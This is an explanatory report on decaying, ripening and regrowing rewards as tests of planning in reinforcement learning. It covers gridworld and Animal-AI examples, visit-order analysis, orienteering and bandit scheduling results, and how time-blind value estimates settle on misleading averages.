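# Decaying and ripening rewards in gridworlds and arenas as tests of planning in reinforcement learning

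## What are decaying and ripening rewards?

A decaying reward loses value with time or use. A ripening reward gains value until something collects it or it reaches a ceiling. Both are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Introductory examples in the field mostly use rewards of fixed value, so a goal is worth one point whether the program reaches it early or late. When values change, the program must also decide which reward to visit first, when to abandon one that is decaying, and whether to wait for one that is still ripening. Such tasks interest researchers because doing well at them seems to require planning, which here means choosing an action by its consequences several steps ahead.

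### The basic terms in one small gridworld

The agent is the program that learns and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. A gridworld, one of the simplest environments, is a board of square cells. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one that is eight cells wide and three high. A robot starts in one corner, (1, 1), and has to reach the opposite corner, (8, 3). At each time step it takes one of four actions (up, down, left or right) and moves one cell, or stays put if the move would take it off the board.

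The state describes the situation at a given step, which here is just the robot's cell. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. Suppose it is 1 for reaching the far corner and 0 for every other move. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the shortest episode on this board takes nine moves.

The agent tries to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards weighted less:

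G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the ninth move contributes 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A robot that arrives on the eleventh move gets about 0.35. Discounting therefore favors reaching a reward sooner, even when the reward itself never changes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, also interprets a discount factor of γ as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. At 0.9, the agent behaves as if it had about ten steps left. At 0, it considers only the next reward. Where the length of the episode is fixed and known, designers can remove discounting by setting γ to 1.

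A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. To improve its policy, an agent commonly learns a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return from a given situation. On the eight-by-three board, correct estimates would be 1 for a cell next to the goal, 0.9 for one two moves away, 0.81 for one three moves away, and so on back to the start. A robot with these estimates can take a shortest route without a map by always stepping to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimate. The agent can learn these estimates because the return from this step equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step. It can therefore correct its estimate for one cell using its estimate for the cell it lands on.

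*Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) distinguishes two broad ways to learn. A model-based agent uses its experience to build a model of the environment's state transitions and rewards, while a model-free agent learns a policy directly from experience. A maze experiment that Richard Sutton reported in 1990, recounted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), illustrates the difference. After every real step, the agent could practise on K imaginary steps generated by its learned model. With K at 50, it came close to the best possible behaviour in roughly three episodes. With K at 0, which makes it an ordinary model-free agent, it needed roughly twenty-five episodes to reach the same level. Someone who saw only the final behaviour could not have told which agent had a model, and every attempt to infer planning from a score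 faces the same difficulty.

The next example removes the corner goal and starts the robot at (4, 2), near the middle of the board. Three cells to its left is a decaying reward that starts at 10 and loses 1 per step. Three cells to its right is a ripening reward that starts at 0 and gains 1 per step, up to a maximum of 10. If the robot goes left first, it collects 7, then crosses six cells and collects 9, for a total of 16. If it goes right first, it collects 3 and then 1, for a total of 4. Both routes take nine moves and collect the same two rewards. Without discounting, the robot could raise its total from 16 to 17 by pausing for one step in front of the ripening reward, which would then be worth 10 instead of 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pause gains nothing, because 10 points one step later are worth exactly as much as 9 points now.

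The example also differs from the original board in that the robot's cell no longer fully describes the situation. A robot at (4, 2) with 10 points available on its left should behave differently from a robot in the same cell at step 50, when the decaying reward is worthless. The state has to include the time, the current values of the rewards, or something else from which the agent can work out those values.

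### Changing goals in the Animal-AI arena

Researchers who want rewards of this sort in a richer setting can use the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated laboratory that looks like a simple video game. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025, in *Behavior Research Methods*) describes its current form. It is designed to let people run experiments from animal psychology on computer programs and human players. The agent takes the place of the animal, and coloured spheres called "goals" take the place of food.

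The arena is a fenced square floor of 40 by 40 units, and the agent is one unit across. The agent has nine actions, which are pushing forwards or backwards, turning six degrees to either side, combining a push with a turn, and doing nothing. To wait for a reward to ripen, it has to choose to do nothing again on every step.

Four kinds of goal change their value as the episode runs:

- A decaying goal starts at a "full" value and falls to an "empty" one. It turns from yellow to grey on the way. Arrows on its surface point inwards, around a black ring that gradually empties.
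- A ripening goal goes the other way, from empty to full and from grey to yellow, with outward arrows and a ring that fills.
- A shrinking goal loses value and physical size together.
- A growing goal gains both, though it stops growing if it runs out of room.

The experimenter sets the full and empty values, and the time between the starting value and the final one. For growing and shrinking goals, the experimenter sets the starting and final sizes and can delay the change by a chosen number of steps. Decaying and ripening goals stay the same size, so only their colour and markings show what they are worth. Size is arguably a worse signal than a ring for an agent that sees in perspective, because a large, distant sphere and a small, nearby one can take up the same area of the image.

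Collecting any of these four goals does not end the episode, which makes them useful for studying order and timing. If the first pickup ended the episode, the agent would face only a single choice between goals. Because the agent can go on to another goal, a badly chosen first visit can reduce the reward from the second, which may have decayed or not yet ripened by the time the agent arrives.

During training the agent has only a first-person view. It cannot see behind itself or through an opaque wall, and goals keep changing while they are out of view. In the terms of *Reinforcement Learning*, the environment is partially observable, meaning that what the agent perceives at one moment does not settle what state the world is in, so it has to maintain some internal record of that state. How hard this makes the task depends a good deal on the observation settings. The camera image can be anything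 from 4 by 4 to 512 by 512 pixels, and at the low end the ring on a distant sphere would be illegible. Experimenters can also replace the camera with "raycasts", beams that report what sort of object they hit and how far away it is, but not the state of the ring. The same arena could therefore be a rather different test for an agent that relies on raycasts alone, which would have to keep time for itself, than for an agent with a sharp camera, which can turn round and look.

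The agent also receives a penalty of 1/T on every step, where T is the time limit in steps, so an agent that does nothing finishes with −1 whatever the limit is. Voudouris and colleagues explain the penalty by analogy with animal experiments, where experimenters often withhold food beforehand so that the animal is keen to get it. Setting T to 0 removes both the limit and the penalty.

The per-step penalty discourages waiting only when the agent can end the episode early. In an arena that contains only decaying and ripening goals, nothing the agent collects ends the episode, so it runs to the limit and every policy incurs the same total penalty of 1. Discounting aside, the penalty then gives the agent no reason to hurry. If the arena also contains an ordinary green goal, which ends the episode on contact, each step spent beside a ripening goal delays the end of the episode and adds 1/T to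 the penalty. Waiting is then worthwhile only while the goal gains more than 1/T per step. With a limit of 500 steps, the penalty is 0.002 per step, so a goal that ripened steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, gaining 0.01 per step, would be well worth waiting for.

### What drives the change

In the Animal-AI arena, a goal's value depends on how many steps have passed, and the agent cannot speed up or slow down the change. In other tasks, the value depends on the agent's own consumption or on the time since its last visit. Rewards rise or fall in all of these tasks, and one simple way to tell them apart is to check what happens to a reward when the agent ignores it for five steps.

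A clock-driven decaying reward has lost value by the time the agent turns back to it (5 points in the gridworld above). The agent therefore faces a scheduling problem with deadlines it cannot change. If the starting values and rates are the same in every episode, the current time alone determines the value of every reward the agent has not yet collected.

A patch, by contrast, gives reward on every step the agent spends there, at a rate that in the pure case falls only while the agent is taking from it. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) modifies Commons Harvest, an apple-gathering game, so that a single agent's reward falls exponentially as it exploits a patch. Suppose the first step in a patch gives a reward of 10 and each later step gives 80% of the one before. The rewards are then 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, and their total never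 exceeds 50. An untouched patch keeps its full value, so the agent doesn't need to hurry to reach it. It does need to decide when to leave, which depends on what else is available and how far away it is. To decide well, the agent needs to know how much it has already taken from each patch, or to judge that from the latest reward, because the time of day doesn't determine how much a patch will give next.

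Food that regrows gains value during the five steps, up to its maximum. An example from nature is a flower that refills with nectar after a bird drains it. Before the first visit, such a reward may look just like a ripening one, but collecting a ripening goal removes it for good, while collecting regrowing food only resets its value to zero. If the agent visits too early, it gets little and restarts the growth. With several sites, it has to schedule its returns and track a separate interval for each site. None of the four changing goals in Animal-AI behaves like this, but the environment does have a button that releases a reward when the agent presses it and then takes a set number of steps to reset, which is an all-or-nothing form of regrowth.

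*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that resembles textbook foraging, but its rewards change with time, whether or not the agent is there to collect them. The agent moves along a track of seven cells with two reward patches three cells apart. The patches alternate, each active for ten steps while the other gives no reward, and the active patch's reward decays exponentially over those ten steps. The best policy is to leave the first patch while it still gives a little reward, go without reward during the walk, and reach the second patch when its reward peaks.

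A standard agent that saw its position and its last twenty actions did not find this pattern. A second agent, trained on a different objective that weighs losses over time, came closer but left each patch a few steps too soon. When Bai and colleagues gave the second agent an encoding of the current time as an extra input, its actions matched the best policy. Comparing the second agent with and without this input is informative because nothing else differs. The result is preliminary and comes from one tiny track, but it fits the sorting, since the state lacked the time and the reward depended on the clock. In a true patch, the same input would probably have helped much less.

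The effects of actions can also depend on time. In a harder variant of the eight-by-three board, vents in three of the columns blow strong winds at certain times, so the same move from the same cell can have different results at different steps. The remedy is again to treat the time as part of the state. This report covers tasks in which the rewards change over time but the effects of moves do not.

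### Where the tasks come from

The oldest of these problems comes from biology. In the 1970s ecologists developed optimal foraging theory, which asks how an animal should divide its time among patches of food to gain the most energy. Its best-known result for patches is Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, which gives a rule for when to leave a patch. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the problem nearly unchanged, with an agent in place of the animal and accumulated reward in place of energy.

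Animal-AI grew out of the laboratory study of animal cognition. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) introduced the arena, the penalty of 1/T per step and seven categories of object, from ramps and walls to food-like spheres. They released the environment alongside a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, with 300 hidden test configurations that covered ten skills. The tests of causal reasoning were meant to show whether an agent could plan ahead. But in that first version a sphere's value stayed the same throughout an episode, so the arena did not test planning with changing rewards.

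*Animal-AI 3* (Voudouris, Alhas and colleagues, 2023) lists decaying, ripening, growing and shrinking goals among the third version's new features, along with the button and dispensers that release food after a delay. Full goals were purple in that version. The release notes for a later version, *Introducing Animal-AI v4.0.0* (Kinds-of-Intelligence-CFI), record that the present yellow replaced purple. The change is cosmetic for a human player, but yellow is a different stimulus for an agent that learned from camera images to associate purple with a high value, so anyone comparing results on these goals needs to know which version produced them.

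## In what order should changing rewards be collected?

If every reward keeps its value and the agent has time to collect them all, the order of its visits affects only how far it walks. When rewards decay and ripen, the order also affects the total value the agent collects, and the best first goal need not be the most valuable one.

### Six orders in a three-goal maze

Consider a maze with three arms that meet at the start, and a goal at the end of each arm. Every goal is 2 steps from the start. Any two goals are 4 steps apart, because the agent has to come back through the middle. An agent that never pauses therefore reaches its goals at steps 2, 6 and 10, whatever order it chooses. At step t the goals have these values:

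- Goal A is worth 10 − 0.2t, so it decays slowly.
- Goal B is worth max(0, 8 − t), so it decays quickly and is worthless from step 8.
- Goal R is worth min(10, t), so it ripens until it reaches a ceiling of 10.

The agent can collect each goal once, and the totals below leave out discounting, which would change the ranking if it were heavy enough.

| Order | Step 2 | Step 6 | Step 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
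| A, B, R | 9.6 | 2 | 10 | 21.6 |
| A, R, B | 9.6 | 6 | 0 | 15.6 |
| B, A, R | 6 | 8.8 | 10 | **24.8** |
| B, R, A | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| R, A, B | 2 | 8.8 | 0 | 10.8 |
| R, B, A | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

The best order earns more than twice as much as the worst, for exactly the same amount of walking.

A greedy agent always heads for the reward currently worth the most. At the start, A is worth 10, B is worth 8 and R is worth nothing, so the agent goes to A. At step 2, B is worth 6 and R is worth 2, so it heads for B, which has fallen to 2 by the time it arrives. It collects R last, for a total of 21.6, which is 3.2 below the maximum possible.

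That figure assumes that the greedy agent sticks with its chosen goal. If it reconsiders at every step, it does worse. On its way back from A it passes the middle at step 4, when B and R are both worth 4. If it continues towards B, one step later R is worth 5 and B only 3, so it turns round and reaches R at step 8. B is worthless by then, and the agent ends with 17.6. A greedy agent that compares what the goals will be worth on arrival does even worse. After A it would compare 2 points from B with 6 from R, choose R, and finish with 15.6. Looking slightly further ahead doesn't always improve the result, and a claim that an agent "beats greedy" means little unless it specifies which greedy agent.

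### What postponing costs

There is a way to find the best order without listing all six. Take any order and swap two visits that are next to each other. All the goals are equally far apart, so the remaining visit happens at the same step as before, and only the two swapped goals change in value. Suppose the agent visits X at step s and Y at step s + 4. This beats the reverse order exactly when

X(s) − X(s + 4) > Y(s) − Y(s + 4).

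Each side is the amount a goal loses if the agent reaches it 4 steps later. The agent should go first to the goal that loses more.

Between steps 2 and 6, B loses 4 points, A loses 0.8 and R gains 4. Between steps 6 and 10, B loses only 2 because it runs out at step 8, while A and R change by the same amounts as before. In both intervals, B loses the most from waiting, followed by A, while R gains. Every order except B, A, R has a neighbouring pair in the wrong sequence, and swapping that pair raises the total. Swapping the first two visits of the greedy route gains 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 points, which is the greedy agent's entire loss.

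The starting values don't affect the best order here. If A were worth 100 points more at every step, the best order would still be B, A, R, and the greedy agent would still lose 3.2 points. The greedy agent goes wrong because it compares how much the goals are worth, when the order should depend on how much they lose by waiting. If all three goals lost the same percentage of their value per step, the most valuable goal would also lose the most points, and in this maze the greedy agent would choose the best order.

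The goals' values matter again when the agent can't reach all of them. If the episode ended at step 6, the agent would have time for two visits, and the best plan would be to visit A and then R, for 15.6. Visiting B and then A would earn 14.8. The agent loses the whole value of any goal it never reaches, so the best plan now skips B, even though B is the most urgent of the three.

Arms of different lengths complicate the comparison because visiting X before Y delays Y by twice the length of X's arm. As long as every goal changes by a fixed number of points per step and the agent doesn't pause, the same swapping argument shows that the agent should visit the goals in descending order of loss per step divided by arm length. Scheduling theorists call the equivalent rule for jobs on a machine Smith's rule, after a 1956 paper by Wayne Smith.

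The recipe can fail when rewards have floors or ceilings. Suppose B's arm is 6 steps long instead of 2. B's ratio is then 1/6, or about 0.17, against 0.1 for A, so the recipe would still put B first. But B has only 2 points left when the agent can first get there, and collecting them first delays A by 12 steps, which lowers A's value by 2.4 points. The order A, B, R now earns 19.6 points and B, A, R earns 19.2. In the better order, B adds nothing to the total, and the trip down its arm only gives R time to ripen.

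### Distances and time limits

Five goals can be collected in 120 orders, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Even with this many orders, the best one can be easy to find. In a maze with equal arms, the visiting times are fixed in advance, so each goal has a known value in each time slot. Finding the best order then means matching goals to slots, which standard methods do quickly even for thousands of goals.

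In an ordinary gridworld there are no fixed slots, because the time of each visit depends on the route so far. A planner can still avoid listing every order by keeping only the best route for each combination of goals already collected, current position and time. With twenty goals there are about a million sets of goals to track, which is manageable, but each extra goal doubles the number. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of places, the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ time for n places, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

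The closest standard problem to collecting rewards under time pressure is orienteering. *Algorithms and Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic k-TSP* (2019) defines it using a set of places with known distances between them and a profit at each place. The task is to find a route from a given starting point, no longer than a limit B, that collects as much profit as possible. For an agent that moves one unit per step, this is the same as collecting rewards that all keep their full value until step B and then vanish together.

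Greedy play can fail badly here. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, with one reward of 11 lying 50 steps from the start and ten rewards of 10 close to the start in the opposite direction. The greedy agent spends the whole episode walking to the 11, when it could have collected 100 by staying near the start.

Ordering rewards that change along arbitrary curves is at least as hard as orienteering, which is a special case of it and is NP-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If an NP-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time, then so could every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and the classes P (solvable) and NP (checkable) would be equal. Most researchers doubt that they are, but nobody has settled the question.

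Researchers have therefore looked for fast methods that are guaranteed to come reasonably close to the optimum. In 2003 Avrim Blum and five co-authors gave the first fast method for orienteering from a fixed start that always collects at least a constant fraction of the best possible profit. They did the same for the discounted-reward travelling salesman problem, which they introduced and motivated by robot navigation. In this problem, a place with reward v yields vγᵗ if the robot first reaches it at step t, where γ is the discount factor, and nothing on later visits. All rewards therefore decay by the same percentage per step. The greedy order would be optimal if all distances were equal, so the difficulty comes entirely from differences in distance.

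By 2019 the best general guarantee for orienteering was a factor of 2 + ε, according to *Algorithms and Adaptivity Gaps*, which means the method always earns nearly half of the optimum or more. For an open floor, which is closer to an arena without walls, Ke Chen and Sariel Har-Peled had already shown how to get as close to the optimum as one likes, though getting closer takes more computation. *Approximation Algorithms for Discounted Graph Search with Norm Objectives* (2026) shows that, for a related discounted search problem on graphs, no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum in all cases unless P equals NP. The proof relies on travelling salesman problems in which every distance is 1 or 2.

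Rewards that expire or become available at different times are harder to handle. *Approximation Algorithms for Orienteering with Time Windows* (2007) deals with places that give a reward only between an opening time and a closing time. The closing time is an abrupt form of decay, and the opening time an abrupt form of ripening. Nikhil Bansal, Blum and two co-authors had given guarantees for these problems in 2004, but theirs weaken as the number of places, n, grows. The reward they guarantee can be smaller than the best possible by a factor of order log n when the places have only deadlines, and log² n when they also have opening times. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithms may do much better in a typical gridworld.

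### Rewards that grow back

When a reward regrows after the agent collects it, the agent needs a repeating schedule. Most of the theory leaves out travel and lets the agent collect from any site on any step, so the agent only has to decide when to return to each site. These problems are called bandits, after the slot machine, and the sites are called "arms".

Nicole Immorlica and Robert Kleinberg introduced recharging bandits in 2018. *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) gives the general form. Each site i has a payoff pᵢ(τ), where τ is the number of steps since the agent last collected there, and the payoff never falls as τ increases. Collecting the payoff resets τ for that site, and the agent aims to maximise its total payoff over a long run.

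Immorlica and Kleinberg assumed that the curves are concave, so each extra step of rest adds no more than the step before. Goal R's curve, min(10, τ), is an example. Concavity makes even spacing best for a single site. Two visits in 20 steps earn 10 + 10 = 20 if the rests are 10 steps each, but only 5 + 10 = 15 if they are 5 and 15. With many sites, perfectly even spacing is usually impossible because two sites will eventually need a visit on the same step. Immorlica and Kleinberg still proved that periodic schedules can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) reports their result that a schedule with a period of at least K/ε steps can earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best long-run average, where K is the number of sites.

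Kleinberg and Mishra (2026), in *NP-Hardness and a PTAS for the Pinwheel Problem*, explain how the method finds such a schedule. It tries every short repeating pattern for the few sites that need frequent visits, and leaves gaps in the pattern for the sites that need rare ones. If a site is due once every thousand steps, it hardly matters whether the visit comes early or late in a ten-step cycle, so the planner only has to check that each cycle has enough gaps. Sites with intermediate intervals would break this separation, so the method skips them and loses only a little reward. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021), in *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, point out that the running time is doubly exponential in 1/ε, so high precision takes too long in practice.

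A greedy agent, which always goes to the site with the largest reward on the current step, collects at least half of the optimal total when the curves are concave. Without concavity, this guarantee does not hold. Laforgue and colleagues give an example with two sites, one of which always gives nothing. The other gives 1 if the agent has left it alone for at least a step, and a tiny amount, say 0.01, if the agent collected there on the previous step. Since 0.01 is more than nothing, the greedy agent never leaves this site, and it collects 1.99 over 100 steps. An agent that alternates between the sites collects 50, because each step spent at the empty site lets the other recover.

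Simchi-Levi and colleagues dropped the concavity assumption and visited each chosen site at a fixed period. They based the periods on powers of two, which makes it easier to avoid two sites falling due on the same step. Sites with periods of 2, 4, 8 and 8 can fill every step without overlapping, but sites with periods of 2 and 3 always fall due together once every six steps. When the agent collects from one site per step, this method guarantees at least a quarter of the optimal reward. Papadigenopoulos and colleagues raised the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, in the long run and on average.

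Their method starts from an idealised problem. Let xᵢ,τ be the share of all steps on which the agent collects from site i after exactly τ steps of rest. The planner then solves:

maximise Σ pᵢ(τ) xᵢ,τ over all sites i and rests τ

subject to Σ xᵢ,τ ≤ 1 over all i and τ, and Σ τ xᵢ,τ ≤ 1 over all τ for each site i.

The shared constraint allows only one visit per step across all the sites, and each site's own constraint keeps its total rest time from exceeding the time elapsed. Computers solve problems of this kind quickly, and the solution gives each site that the agent should use a single target interval, with at most one exception. The intervals may still clash, because the idealised problem ignores which steps the visits fall on. The method therefore gives each site a random starting point, and when several sites are due on the same step, it collects from the best one.

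The figure is 63% because of the steps this wastes. Suppose twenty identical sites each come due once every twenty steps, with independent random starting points. The chance that none is due on a given step is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. As the number of sites grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

Blocking bandits are a special case in which the regrowth is all or nothing. *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version in which a site gives its reward and then becomes unavailable for a set number of steps. An example adapted from that paper shows why order matters. Two sites give 1 each and can be collected once every four steps. A third gives r, somewhat less than 1, and can be collected once every two steps. The best schedule alternates between the third site and the other two, and collects 2 + 2r every four steps. The greedy agent takes both of the better sites first,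 then the third, and then has no site available for a step, so it collects 2 + r. When r is one half, it gets 2.5 out of a possible 3. As r approaches 1, its share of the best total falls towards three quarters.

Basu and colleagues proved that, in the long run, greedy play earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum, whatever the rewards and delays. In their worst example it earns three quarters, so the true worst case may be better than the bound. They also tried a refinement that picks the available site with the highest reward per step of delay, which can do far worse. Suppose ten sites can each pay 1 once every ten steps, and an eleventh pays 0.11 on every step. An agent following the refined rule always picks the eleventh site, because 0.11 per step is more than 0.1. An agent that cycled through the other ten would earn 1 on every step, about nine times as much.

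Some rewards fall with repeated use and recover with rest, like a patch that refills while the agent is away. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, analysed a version in which each visit adds to the drop in a site's reward and the drop fades with time. If all the sites are identical, greedy play is optimal and visits them in a fixed rotation. If they differ, an agent can sometimes collect more by leaving the best site alone for longer than a greedy agent would. Leqi and colleagues also bounded how far an agent that plans w steps at a time can fall short of the best possible total. Over T steps the bound is roughly proportional to T/w, so doubling the planning window about halves it. With a window of √T, which is 100 steps in a run of 10,000, the average shortfall per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. Foussoul, Goyal and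 colleagues (2023), in *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions*, later gave a polynomial-time method that almost matches the 63% guarantee for rewards that both wear out and recover, provided that use never raises a payoff and rest never lowers it.

### How hard is the exact answer?

All these guarantees are for approximate schedules. To show that the exact optimum is hard to find, Basu and colleagues related blocking bandits to pinwheel scheduling. A pinwheel problem has a list of tasks and one slot per step, and task i must run at least once in every aᵢ steps. The density is the sum of the fractions 1/aᵢ, which is the minimum share of slots that the tasks need. No schedule exists if the density is above 1, and one may not exist even if the density is 1 or less. Tasks with limits of 2, 4 and 4 fit, but tasks with limits of 2, 3 and 1,000 do not, even though their density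 is only about 0.83. Whenever the rare task takes a slot, the task with limit 2 needs the slots on either side, so the task with limit 3 misses its deadline.

Basu and colleagues proved that finding the best blocking-bandit schedule is at least as hard as pinwheel scheduling at a density of exactly 1. They concluded that no algorithm can find the best schedule in time polynomial in the numbers involved unless the randomized exponential time hypothesis is false. Under that hypothesis, even algorithms that flip coins need time 2^(cn), for some constant c above 0, to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables.

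In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm, whose running time Fortnow gives as about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)). This also refutes the randomized version, since a deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that uses no random bits. The corollary therefore no longer rules anything out as Basu and colleagues worded it. But Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity also stresses that refuting the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. In this case, the hardness has other support.

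The corollary had part of that support from the start, because it relied on a theorem from *A New Perspective on the Windows Scheduling Problem* (Jacobs and Longo, 2014) that assumes less than the hypothesis does. The theorem assumes only that no randomized algorithm solves such logic puzzles in an expected time of about n to the power log n log log n. The October algorithm is much slower than that, so it does not contradict this assumption.

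Proofs from 2026 assume only that P differs from NP. In April, Kleinberg and Mishra showed that pinwheel scheduling is NP-hard even at density 1, and that the same construction makes the planning problem behind recharging bandits NP-hard. Their proof uses exponentially large task limits, which left open whether pinwheel scheduling becomes easy when the limits are modest. In September, *Dense Pinwheel Packing Is Strongly NP-Complete* (Kobayashi, Lin and Swernofsky, 2026) showed that it remains NP-hard even then. Combined with the reduction by Basu and colleagues, this result restores the old conclusion about blocking bandits on a safer assumption.

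Exact pinwheel scheduling becomes even harder when the density is slightly below 1. At density 1, each task must recur at exactly its limit, so one starting time per task describes the whole schedule, and a computer can check it quickly. Below density 1, the gaps between a task's repeats can vary, and the shortest repeating schedule may be too long to write out. *Pinwheel Scheduling is PSPACE-Complete* (Fotakis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a schedule exists is then among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. However, a schedule always exists if the density is at most 5/6.

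An agent in a gridworld cannot jump from one site to another, so travel time matters. Fotakis and colleagues cite a result by Ho and Ouaknine on a single drone that must keep revisiting its targets before their deadlines, with a given flying time between each pair. This problem is also PSPACE-complete. A gridworld in which the agent must keep watering tomatoes that dry out is a small problem of the same general kind.

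All of these results concern how the computation grows as sites are added, so a small board can still be solved exactly. If the eight-by-three board holds four regrowing rewards, each of which recovers fully in ten steps, the agent's position and the recovery of each reward together allow 24 × 10⁴ = 240,000 situations. A laptop can compute the best move in every one. For a board of that size, the designer can measure an agent against the true optimum and does not need a 63% guarantee.

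## What does a changing reward do to the values an agent learns?

A planner that knows how every goal's value changes can compute the best order in which to visit the goals, but a learning agent starts without that knowledge and has to estimate the values from the rewards it collects. If those rewards depend on the time and the agent's state doesn't include the time, the estimates settle on averages, which can lead the agent to choose a bad order however long it practises.

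### How the estimates go wrong

Many agents learn through the temporal-difference update. After a move from state s to state s′ that brings reward r, the agent changes its estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target, r + γV(s′), is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state the agent has reached. The learning rate α, often a small number such as 0.1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Correcting one estimate with another is called bootstrapping. The last step of an episode has no next state, so its target is just r.

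This works well when the state contains everything relevant. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the averaged form of the update brings the estimates closer to the true values each time the agent applies it.

In the three-goal maze, goal B starts at 8 and loses 1 per step. Suppose the agent's estimate for the cell next to B is 3 and α is 0.1. The agent collects B at step 2, gets 6, and raises the estimate to 3.3. In the next episode it arrives at step 10, gets nothing, and lowers the estimate to 2.97. No single number is right for both visits, so the estimate hovers around an average.

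An agent that has tried all six orders equally often has received an average of 8.8 from A, 6 from R and 2.67 from B. If it ranks the goals by these averages, it visits them in the order A, R, B and earns 15.6, whereas B, A, R would have earned 24.8. B's average is low because the agent reached it second or third in four of the six orders.

The averages also depend on the order the agent has been following. Suppose a trainer made it follow the best order until its older experience had faded from the averages. It would then record 6 for B, 8.8 for A and 10 for R. Without the trainer, it would switch to R, A, B, which has the lowest total of any order, 10.8. That order yields 2 for R, 8.8 for A and 0 for B, so the agent would switch again, to A, R, B. The new order yields 9.6 for A, 6 for R and 0 for B. This ranking matches the order the agent is already following, so it would not switch again.

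Bootstrapping adds a further error. Suppose a short route and a long route lead through the same last cell to a decaying goal, which is worth 8 after the short route and 2 after the long one. If the agent takes each route equally often, it estimates the last cell's value as 5. Without discounting, bootstrapping spreads that 5 back along both routes, so the agent has no reason to prefer the short one. A Monte Carlo method instead averages the complete returns that followed each visit. It still values the shared cell at 5, but it values the short route at 8 and the long one at 2.

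In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) used this kind of disagreement to detect missing information. They proved that the gap between the two estimates is always zero when the agent's observations amount to a complete state, and almost never zero in a broad class of environments where they don't. They also trained agents with memory to keep the gap small. These agents often did significantly better than otherwise identical agents with a single value network, and never did worse.

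A time limit can cause the same trouble even when the rewards are fixed, because a goal the agent can no longer reach in time is worth nothing. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) built a gridworld with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move lost the agent 1 point, staying put lost it nothing, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent that starts four moves from the nearest goal should therefore stay put.

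Their time-blind agent didn't learn this. In about a third of its updates, time ran out after the move and the target was just −1. In the rest, the agent bootstrapped from the next cell. With their discount factor of 0.99, this works out to a value of 49 for a cell next to the larger goal, about 31 at two moves away, 20 at three and 12 at four, where the correct value is 0. The trained agent always headed for the closest goal, even when it lacked the time to get there. An agent with a separate table of values for each time step learned to stay put when both goals were out of reach.

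### A changing world or a hidden clock?

Researchers call an environment non-stationary when its rewards or the effects of actions change over time. In the maze, Goal A's value falls during each episode, but the rule is always the same. Goal A is worth 10 − 0.2t, so an agent with a clock in its state would find the rewards consistent. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) makes the same distinction between changes in an environment's physics and the non-stationarity an agent can experience because it perceives the state imperfectly.

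The rules can also change between episodes. If B lost 1 point per step during the first thousand episodes and 0.1 per step afterwards, a clock that restarted with each episode would not reveal the difference. The agent would have to notice that its estimates were out of date and relearn them. In a deterministic environment, a designer can tell these cases apart by repeating the same moves at the same steps in two episodes. If the rewards match, the agent needs a clock, and if they differ, something other than the step count has changed.

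Some tasks fall in between. In Animal-AI, an experimenter can give a decaying goal a different starting value and rate of decay in each episode. An agent then can't determine the goal's value from the time alone, but if it has seen the goal twice, it can work out how fast the value is falling.

Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) treat changing rewards as one form of hidden information in *Forager*, a gridworld without edges where an agent collects mushrooms and usually sees only the cells around it. Designers can make the mushrooms rot, losing value on every step, or change how rewarding a type of mushroom is over the agent's lifetime. Much research on such never-ending tasks has focused on loss of plasticity, in which a neural network gradually loses its ability to learn. Tang and colleagues found that remedies for this problem helped somewhat, but giving the agent a memory helped more. Even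 the agents with memory did worse than comparison programs that searched for mushrooms.

### Showing the agent the value or the time

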